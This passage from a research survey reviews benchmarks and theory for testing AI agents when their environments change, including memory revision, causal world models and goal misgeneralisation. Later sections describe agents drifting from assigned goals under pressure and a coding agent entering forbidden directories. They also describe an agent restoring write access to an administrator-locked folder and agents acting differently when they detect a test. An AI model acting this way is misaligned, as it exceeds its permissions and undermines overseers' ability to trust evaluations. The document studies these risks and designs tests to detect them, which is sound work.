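| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

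Memory roughly tripled the scores of the first five models. No model recorded more than 37.6% of the changed facts after the first affected task, but this figure understates how well agents revise, because a single task may not reveal every changed fact and the total includes facts the agent had never learned.

Huang and colleagues therefore also followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes, before the change, were correct about the facts that would change and at least one that would not.

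| Tasks since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts, correctly updated | 21% | 43% | 59% | 65% |
| Unchanged facts, still correct | 89% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

In these cases, the agents' main weakness was keeping false notes; they rarely lost information that was still true. The averages for 19 of the 20 models showed this pattern.

The delay arose partly because agents didn't see the new facts, and partly because they failed to record or keep facts they had seen. In the file system, agents had 92 of the 122 changed facts right four tasks after the change. Of the other 30, they had never looked up 4, had looked up 12 but never recorded them correctly, and had recorded 14 correctly but later lost them. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, noted the new folders after one task but had dropped them two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the new folders in one file and left the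 old ones in another, so its notes contradicted each other.

In one example, GPT-5.5 successfully revised its notes after a delivery to a replaced folder failed. It first wrote that the record was stale and that it should look up the current folder and policy before trying again. Two tasks later it looked them up, changed the folder in its notes and left five other details alone. It then made five more deliveries without having to look anything up.

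Looking things up can use resources that an agent needs for the task itself. In one medical-records task, agents had a budget of 17 units to correct four forms. Each correction took two units and each check took five. All four models in the comparison already had the right information in their notes. GPT-5.4 made three checks and had enough left for only one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro made one check and corrected all four forms, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all four without checking. Trusting old notes worked because nothing relevant had changed yet, but the rules for corrections changed before the next task.

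Each model worked through each series only once with its memory kept, and every series included a change, so the valid notes that went missing may reflect ordinary rewriting rather than a response to the change. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with GPT-6 Astra on about 99% of decisions, but both models come from OpenAI and were also contestants, so people should check a sample. The larger gap for studying the conflict between stability and plasticity is that none of the 26 changes restores earlier conditions, so an agent that deleted every outdated note would lose nothing. The railway application comes closest because it replaces one group of trains twice, but the second replacement introduces a third set rather than restoring the original.

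### A switch between two science tasks

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, did return agents to an earlier task. Their system, SpeedRunner, stores skills as short programs that the agent can call. After every ten runs, a second agent searches the records for recurring failures and adds, rewrites or deletes programs. They compared SpeedRunner with ASI, which adds new programs but never removes any, and OPO, which rewrites the agent's written instructions.

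All three used GPT-5.4-mini in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. The agents trained on electricity tasks for 200 runs, switched to classification tasks, and then took the electricity test again. The table shows how their electricity test results changed from before the switch to after it.

| Method | Success on the first task | Cost of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
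| ASI | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| OPO | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

SpeedRunner finished with about 40 programs and ASI with about 160. Keeping everything seems to have protected ASI's old skills but made them less efficient to use, whereas SpeedRunner gave up a little success for a large gain in efficiency. The changes in success could easily be chance, though, because with 30 test episodes and three runs per method, they amount to net differences of three, four and five episodes out of 90. The differences in efficiency are much larger, but they also come from only three runs of one small model.

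The two tasks also need largely different knowledge. A program for building a circuit is no use for classifying living things, but it remains correct and works again when the electricity task returns. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent forgets old skills while learning new ones. It doesn't penalise an agent for keeping a lesson that has become false, so it favours append-only memory more than a silent change would.

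### Giving every agent the same failures

Agents usually learn from their own runs, so one may do better than another because it happened to have a more instructive failure. *BenchTrace* removes this luck by giving every agent the same recordings. Its 1,821 episodes come from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and web shopping, and annotators have marked where and why each episode went wrong.

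To test whether a lesson lasts, the benchmark shows the agent a recording with a particular type of failure, followed by up to nine recordings without it. The agent then takes over a run just before the same type of failure would occur. The failure avoidance rate is the share of these runs in which the agent avoids the failure. A separate set of questions tests the quality of the agent's reflection, so a tester can distinguish an agent that never understood the failure from one that understood it and later forgot.

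The two models tested, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, recognised whether an episode had gone wrong in about 94% of cases. They were much worse at diagnosing the failure. Even when the question pointed to the right step, Qwen3-32B named the right type of failure 45% of the time and GPT-4.1 56%. Both models detected, located and diagnosed the failure correctly in fewer than 30% of episodes.

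In the text adventures, most methods also avoided far fewer failures when nine unrelated recordings separated the lesson from the test than when the test immediately followed the lesson. ReMem, which selects and condenses what it keeps, did best after the longest delay, avoiding 36.4% of failures when the lesson came from the same episode as the test. Agents without memory avoided 30.1% of failures across all the text-adventure tests, so even ReMem may have retained only a small benefit.

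Agents also applied lessons too literally. When the lesson came from a different subtask and the test followed immediately, agents using any of the memory methods made less progress in the game than the agent without a memory. The harm shrank as more recordings came between the lesson and the test. The agents may have benefited from more varied experience, or they may have forgotten the unhelpful lesson.

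The failure avoidance rate is somewhat noisy, since its automatic scoring matched human and model annotations only 81.8% of the time. A more important limitation for studying repeated changes is that the recordings in between never contradict the lesson, so BenchTrace measures whether an agent keeps and applies a valid lesson, but not whether it drops one that has stopped being true. The benchmark could easily be extended to test this by including a recording in which the old advice fails, then testing the agent both where the advice still holds and where it doesn't.

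### Evidence and pressure

An agent that revises its lessons readily may also revise them for bad reasons. If the folder returns a permission error, the reporting agent has evidence that something has changed, but if a colleague keeps insisting that the folder "never works", it may have none. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction, although the beliefs are a user's and not the agent's own. The agent follows a simulated user through 10 to 50 conversations and estimates the user's views on matters such as a medical treatment, each on a scale from −1 to 1. In some conversations the user changes their mind because of new evidence. In others there is no new evidence, and the benchmark tests whether the conversation alone shifts the view.

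The benchmark has four measures:

- Belief revision accuracy is the average of 1 − (error in the agent's estimate) / (size of the user's change) over conversations with new evidence. If a user's trust in a treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the agent estimates 0.2, the accuracy is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.
- The drift coherence score is meant to reward stability when there is no new evidence. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the agent's estimate and the change in the user's view, so it falls when the two move in the same direction.
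- The contradiction resolution rate is the share of the user's contradictions that the agent acknowledges and reconciles, as judged by people, with partial credit for an implicit acknowledgement.
- The evidence sensitivity index is the share of conversations with evidence in which the agent's estimate moves by more than 0.15, minus the same share for conversations without evidence.

The first and last measures would transfer well to self-revising agents. A tester could measure how often the reporting agent changes its method after a real failure, and subtract how often it does so after an unsupported complaint. The tester should report both rates alongside this index, because an agent that changes its method after 90% of failures and 50% of complaints scores 0.4, the same as one that changes its method after 40% of failures and no complaints.

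The drift coherence score has a more serious problem. It gives a perfect 1 whenever the user's view stays the same, as it should without new evidence, however far the agent's estimate moves. It also gives a score close to zero to an agent that accurately follows a change in the user's view. Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between revision accuracy and resistance to drift. When it could retrieve earlier conversations, GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.83 on revision accuracy and 0.61 on resistance to drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Some of that trade-off may arise because the drift coherence score penalises accurate tracking. All seven models are from GPT-4o's generation, so the figures don't show how current systems perform.

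Evidence and pressure are hard to separate because a statement can be evidence. An administrator's announcement that the folder is locked is a good reason to stop using it, even if no save has failed yet. But agents can give such statements too much weight. When Ding and colleagues planted invalid memories, those worded as lasting updates or authoritative corrections misled agents more than those that were merely recent. A test of self-revision should therefore include both true and false announcements and give the agent a way to check them.

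### Memory upkeep or strategy revision

A test can measure how well an agent revises its strategy only if a lesson the agent learned earlier becomes false and its later actions count towards the score. Earlier conditions must also return to show what the agent lost by revising it.

| Design | Does an old lesson become false? | Do later actions count? | Do earlier conditions return? |
|---|---|---|---|
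| ReScopeBench | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScienceWorld switch | No | Yes | Yes |
| BenchTrace | No | Yes | They never change |
| BeliefShift | Yes, about the user | No, mainly estimates of beliefs | Not scored separately |

BenchTrace and the ScienceWorld switch therefore mostly test how well an agent maintains its memory. SpeedRunner does revise strategies, since its programs determine how the agent acts, but switching tasks doesn't require it to replace any of them. BeliefShift tests how well an agent maintains a record about someone else.

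ReScopeBench comes closest to testing revision, although most of its changes only require the agent to replace a fact or requirement within a procedure that otherwise still works. Two of the 26 changes alter the tools, or the sequence of tools, needed to complete the job. In the course-registration application, for instance, some students must now join a queue before the agent can promote them to a place. These two changes most directly require a new strategy, so reporting each model's results on them separately would be more informative about self-revision than the overall averages.

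None of the four designs isolates a revision of the rule an agent uses to pick its strategies. Such a revision should make each later change harm performance less than the one before. In ReScopeBench's series with three changes, average scores over the four tasks starting at each change rose from 68.6 to 70.5 to 72.5, but the later tasks were different and may have been easier. Returning repeatedly to the same conditions would give a fairer comparison. The labeller loses one report every time the working method switches between the folder and e-mail. If an agent at first loses one report per switch and later loses none, because it has begun to check which method works before sending anything, it has changed its rule. The switches should come at irregular intervals so that an agent can't avoid the losses by learning the schedule.

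## What success under change shows about an agent's knowledge and goals

When the reporting agent's folder becomes read-only, the agent might restore its own write access and save the report as usual. It may believe that a fault locked the folder, or it may know that an administrator locked it and disregard that. An agent's choices depend on both its knowledge and its goals, so an observer can infer one from its behaviour only by assuming something about the other.

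### A theorem about knowledge

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) take the agent's goal as known and ask what the agent must know to do well under many shifts. They describe the environment as a set of variables, such as whether maintenance is under way and whether the folder is locked. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each variable's values are given its direct causes. Unlike correlations alone, it can therefore predict what happens when someone intervenes, for example by starting maintenance at an unusual time.

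The agent makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the variables. A shift can be a local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one of several interventions happens at random with stated probabilities. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not affect any variable that its reward depends on, and that no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.

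Suppose that under every such shift σ, the agent's regret is at most δ:

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

Here U is the reward, π_σ is the agent's policy under σ, and π*_σ is the best policy. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows how rewards depend on decisions and variables can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone. The model covers every variable that affects the reward, directly or indirectly. For a variable *v* with direct causes *pa*, the reconstructed probability P′ satisfies

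|P′(*v* | *pa*) − P(*v* | *pa*)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A causal model reconstructed from an imperfect agent may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model contains enough information to choose low-regret policies under these shifts.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet the assumptions. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average. The best decision never depends on such a variable, so the agent's choices provide no information about it.

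### Reading a probability from choices

An example with two variables shows how the proof works. The reporting agent must choose between saving a report in the folder and e-mailing it, without seeing whether maintenance is under way or whether the folder is locked. A saved report is worth 1 if the folder is unlocked and 0 if it is locked. An e-mailed report is always worth 0.6, because the manager has to file it by hand.

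The observer wants to know *p*, the probability that the folder is unlocked when someone starts maintenance. The observer tells the agent that one of two things will happen: with probability *q* someone will start maintenance, and otherwise someone will unlock the folder. The folder is then worth *qp* + (1 − *q*) on average, and e-mail is still worth 0.6. The two options are equally good when

*q* = 0.4 / (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1 − 0.4/*q*.

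The observer repeats the question with higher and higher values of *q*. If a perfect agent switches from the folder to e-mail at *q* = 0.57, *p* must be about 0.30.

The observer then does the same for stopping maintenance. This time the alternative is that someone locks the folder, so the folder is worth *qp′*, where *p′* is the probability that it is unlocked when maintenance stops. If the agent switches from e-mail to the folder at *q* = 0.63, *p′* is 0.6/0.63, or about 0.95. Because the two probabilities, 0.30 and 0.95, differ, maintenance must affect the lock. If an administrator usually did maintenance and locked the folder at the same time, but neither caused the other, starting or stopping maintenance would not affect the lock and the probabilities would be equal.

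An observer can estimate *p* less precisely from an imperfect agent. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent could switch to e-mail anywhere between *q* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.64, so the observer's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.38. The observer would still detect the large effect of maintenance in this example, but might miss a small one.

### Extensions to longer tasks

The 2024 theorem applies only to agents that don't affect their environments, but most agents do. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove that restriction and again conclude that agents able to adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model.

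Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change the question. Their environment stays the same, and the agent has to achieve many different goals in it. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another with an error of at most

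√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An observer can estimate how often a save succeeds by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "at most *k* of the next *n* saves succeed" and "more than *k* succeed". The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of *k* at which it changes its choice indicates the success rate. For a save that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error limit on this estimate is 0.25 for sequences of 10 sub-goals and 0.02 for sequences of 1,000. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action don't need a model of these probabilities, so the observer can't learn the probabilities from their choices.

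Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose maintenance and locks always appear together. An agent can plan under ordinary conditions by predicting that they will appear together, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction once somebody starts maintenance independently.

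Two results from 2026 relax the conditions further. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that see only part of the environment or choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with a limit on average regret, which is closer to what benchmarks report and covers agents that may still fail some tasks completely. Richens and colleagues had already recovered a fairly accurate model from such agents in a small simulation with 20 states and five actions.

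### From the theorem to a benchmark

The theorem does not show that an agent with a high score on a shift benchmark must have a causal model of its environment, because benchmarks differ from the theorem's setting in several ways.

In the theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by defining an agent as a map from shifts to policies. In their example, an AI system that answers weather questions learns that a wind gauge has jammed and stops relying on its readings. The nearest equivalent in a benchmark is a disclosed test, such as the version of Singh and colleagues' tasks in which the agent is told what has changed. In a silent test, an agent with a perfect causal model can still lose its first report because nobody told it that maintenance had begun, so failing such a test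 is not evidence of a poor model.

Success would be stronger evidence if the agent weren't told about the shift. Richens and Everitt note that an agent that meets the regret limit without knowing the shift could also meet it when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem covers it too. However, few agents could meet a strict limit from the first decision after a silent change. If the reporting agent uses the folder because it doesn't know about the maintenance, it earns 0.30 on average instead of 0.60, a regret of 0.30. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models a silent test more closely, with an agent that keeps a running estimate of which shift has occurred. But that agent plans with a causal model it already has, so the framework shows how such a model could help without showing that an agent needs one.

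Benchmarks also sample far too few shifts for the theorem, which requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. If the tester starts maintenance only once and sees a perfect agent choose e-mail, the tester learns only that *p* is at most 0.60. Finding the value of *p* takes a series of mixtures. AGNI's 345 changed tasks don't provide such a series, because they are spread over many environments and none varies the probability of a change in small steps. The theorem also assumes that the observer can query the agent's exact policy as often as needed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each showed only one action, which the agent chose partly at random.

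The theorem also does not require self-revision. A programmer could work out the best decision for each shift and store the results in a fixed table, with entries such as "if maintenance starts with probability *q*, use the folder up to *q* = 0.57 and e-mail above that". A program that looked up its decisions in this table would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the observer could read the same probabilities from it. The table contains causal information because the programmer needed that information to write it, but the program never assesses a decision or replaces a rule. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their own result proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

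A reflective agent may recover without having had a good model beforehand. If it fails to save to two folders, succeeds with a third, and remembers which one worked, it has learned what it needed after the change. The theorem concerns agents that choose well without retraining or practice in the changed environment. A test that allows several attempts measures a mix of earlier knowledge and new learning. Only the first decision after the change is disclosed comes close to isolating earlier knowledge.

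The observer also needs to know the agent's goal to calculate *p*. If e-mail were worth 0.7 to the agent instead of 0.6, the agent would switch at *q* = 0.43. An observer who still assumed 0.6 would calculate *p* as 0.07 instead of 0.30 and wrongly conclude that maintenance almost always locks the folder.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In the classic example, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, agents trained on levels of the platform game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had always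 earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

These agents would have scored well on a test that changed the obstacles but left the coin at the far right. Moving the coin would have lowered their scores, but an observer who looked only at the scores might have blamed poor navigation. To detect a wrong goal, a test needs a shift under which the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different behavior, and a record of what the agent did.

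The reporting agent could have a similar problem. If its training always counted an error-free save as success, it might have learned to make the save command succeed rather than to get the report to the manager. Both goals lead to the same behavior until the manager starts reading a different folder. The old command still runs without errors, so an agent with the wrong goal has no reason to change where it saves the report.

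Friedl and colleagues show that better feedback doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Their weather system trains on questions whose answers its developers can check, such as the temperature, and then has to answer questions about sunshine, which the developers cannot observe. An honest system would report its own best estimate, while another might report whatever the developers would judge to be true. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Both systems can earn the highest possible training reward under every shift, so adaptability under that reward doesn't show which goal a system has.

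### Goal drift

An agent that starts with the right goal may also depart from it during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment firm. They instructed the agent to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent read news and e-mails, then bought and sold stocks. One group of stocks suited the assigned goal and the other suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit. The two goals required mutually exclusive actions.

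In one setting, the agent faced pressure to change course from news articles praising competitors and e-mails in which stakeholders and employees complained about the fund's direction, but nobody told it to change its goal. In another setting, the agent was instructed to pursue the competing goal first, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal. It had to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch back. A third setting combined the two.

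The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, in the baseline run (φ_b) and the evaluated run (φ_e). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, the agent's failure to sell stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

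Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted from their goal to some degree. When their instructions told them to maximise profit without special emphasis on that goal, their scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal. These models date from 2024, so the figures are no guide to current systems.

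The score slightly exaggerates drift because it counts any movement towards the assigned goal as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. If chance alone moved the share up by ten points in half of the pairs and down by ten points in the other half, the average score would be 0.05, which is far too small to explain scores above 0.5.

The nature of the drift is less certain. An agent that keeps its profitable stocks after the temporary phase may have adopted profit as its goal, or it may just be repeating a familiar pattern of trades, as in perseveration. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer, which favours the second explanation. An agent might also reasonably treat e-mailed complaints from stakeholders as evidence of what its employer now wants. Researchers could send the agent matching messages, one from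 someone with clear authority to change the goal and one from someone without it, to see whether it distinguishes between them.

### Stepping back from a plan and from its goal

An agent needs to abandon plans that don't work, and the same ability might lead it to abandon its goal. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, develop this argument. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with the most general aim at the top. For the reporting agent, it might look like this:

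1. Do what the company wants.
2. Get the weekly report to the manager.
3. Save it in the shared folder.
4. Use the usual save command.

Stepping back means dropping one or more of the lower items and planning again from what remains. After a permission error, the agent might drop items 3 and 4 and send the report by e-mail. Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should step back if replanning from some item in the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back before then wastes time reaching the same plan again, and waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent would reject if it reconsidered.

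This rule applies to the highest items as well as the lower ones. Suppose the agent does what the company wants only because it has never examined that aim, and would reject it on reflection. Replanning from the top would then change its next action, so under the rule it should step back. The argument therefore holds only if capable agents come close to following the rule at every level and would reject their highest aims on reflection.

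The experiments provide limited support. To test the first premise, Lucassen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted the model's written reasoning at intervals to ask whether it should switch, then compared its answers with when it actually switched. A separate experiment looked for circular preferences in the same two models. Lucassen and colleagues report that both risk factors increased with scale and capability, but a comparison of two old models can't establish a trend. Changing methods in an algebra problem is also very different from reconsidering a goal. In the sample solution they print, the model factored the equation correctly before it switched, so not every switch happened because factoring had failed.

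One objection to the argument itself is that people drop failing approaches many times a day but rarely question their main aims in life, which suggests that the ability to reconsider an approach need not extend to higher-level goals. One reply is that people's small plans fail often and their life plans seldom fail so clearly, whereas an agent doing difficult research would regularly meet major failures. Another objection is that an agent can examine a goal and keep it. The claim that examination would overturn the goal is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that conflicts between an agent's values work much as they do in people. Developers might also train agents to step back quickly from recent mistakes but not from their instructions, and restart an agent that gets stuck.

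The question matters more when agents have lasting memory. If an agent without memory questions its goal, any conclusion it reaches is lost when the session ends. An agent that learns continually could save that conclusion and act on it for months, and agents that share a memory could pass it on. People can look for such changes in written memories, but the changes are much harder to find in updated weights. Tests of repeated change could therefore check whether an agent's saved lessons concern only its methods or have begun to alter its goal.

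### The read-only folder as a safety question

Arike and colleagues describe a coding agent that at first respects limits on which files it may change but gradually starts working in forbidden directories. An agent facing the read-only folder could cross such a limit in a single step. Its account may be able to restore write access, for instance because it owns the folder, but that doesn't mean the agent has permission to do so.

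A tester could make two versions of the task with the same folder and the same error message. In one, a notice says that a disk fault made the folder read-only and that its users may restore access. In the other, the notice says that an administrator has locked the folder for an audit. E-mail is an acceptable alternative in both. Three agents might behave like this:

| Agent | Restores access after the fault | Restores access during the audit | Reports delivered |
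|---|---|---|---|
| Always restores access | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always switches to e-mail | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads the notice and follows it | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All three agents get full marks on a completion score. If e-mail is also unavailable, the score becomes misleading, because during the audit the agent that always restores access still delivers every report, while the agent that respects the lock delivers none. Training on this score would reward agents for overriding the lock.

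To distinguish recovery from a breach, the test has to specify several things before the run:

- why the folder became read-only, and whether someone intended it
- which changes the agent may make, and who can authorise others
- what the agent can find out about both, for example from a notice, a log or a person it can ask
- what it should do if no permitted method works, such as reporting the problem and stopping

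The test should then score completion and breaches separately, and record every permission change, including any that the agent later reverses. A third version with only the error message is also useful because it shows what the agent does when it can't know why the folder is locked. Restoring access in that version is not clear evidence of disregard.

Even a clear breach doesn't show whether the cause was the agent's knowledge or its goals. An agent that restores access to a locked folder during an audit may have missed the notice explaining the lock. The tester can stop a copy of the agent just before it restores access and ask why the folder is locked. If the copy gives the right reason and the original still restores access, ignorance probably doesn't explain the breach. If the copy gives the wrong reason, a more prominent notice may be enough to prevent the breach.

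### From test to deployment

Suppose an agent respects all 50 deliberate locks in a test. If its true breach rate were 5.8%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The result is therefore compatible with up to 58 breaches per 1,000 locks, assuming that the locks the agent meets in use resemble those in the test. The agent could breach locks more often if they had no notice or the deadline were more urgent.

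The agent may also change after the test. After months of work, its memory will be full of its own experiences, which a tester can't easily simulate realistically in advance. Periodically testing a copy of the deployed agent, with its memory intact, would deal with this problem but cost more.

If the agent recognises that it is in a test, its behaviour can depend on that too, just as it can depend on maintenance or a lock. A tester who varies every other condition learns how the agent behaves in tests, but not how it would behave outside them. For example, an agent might respect every lock when it detects a test but restore access when it doesn't.

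Realistic materials reduce the risk. Arike and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge their generated texts and kept only those it rated more likely to be real than synthetic. But the same model had written many of the texts and was one of the models tested. An agent also sees a whole sequence of events, which may look artificial even if each e-mail is convincing.

A tester can check whether the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested by telling some copies that they are in a test and others that the work is live, with everything else the same. If the copies that believe the work is live restore access more often, the ordinary test score is too favourable. If there is no difference, the agent may behave consistently, or it may not have believed what the tester told it. The company can also keep measuring after deployment by logging each attempt to change permissions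 and checking whether anyone had authorised it. These records cover the agent's behaviour in real use, but the company learns of a breach only after the agent has attempted it, so it should start with folders where a wrong change is easy to undo.
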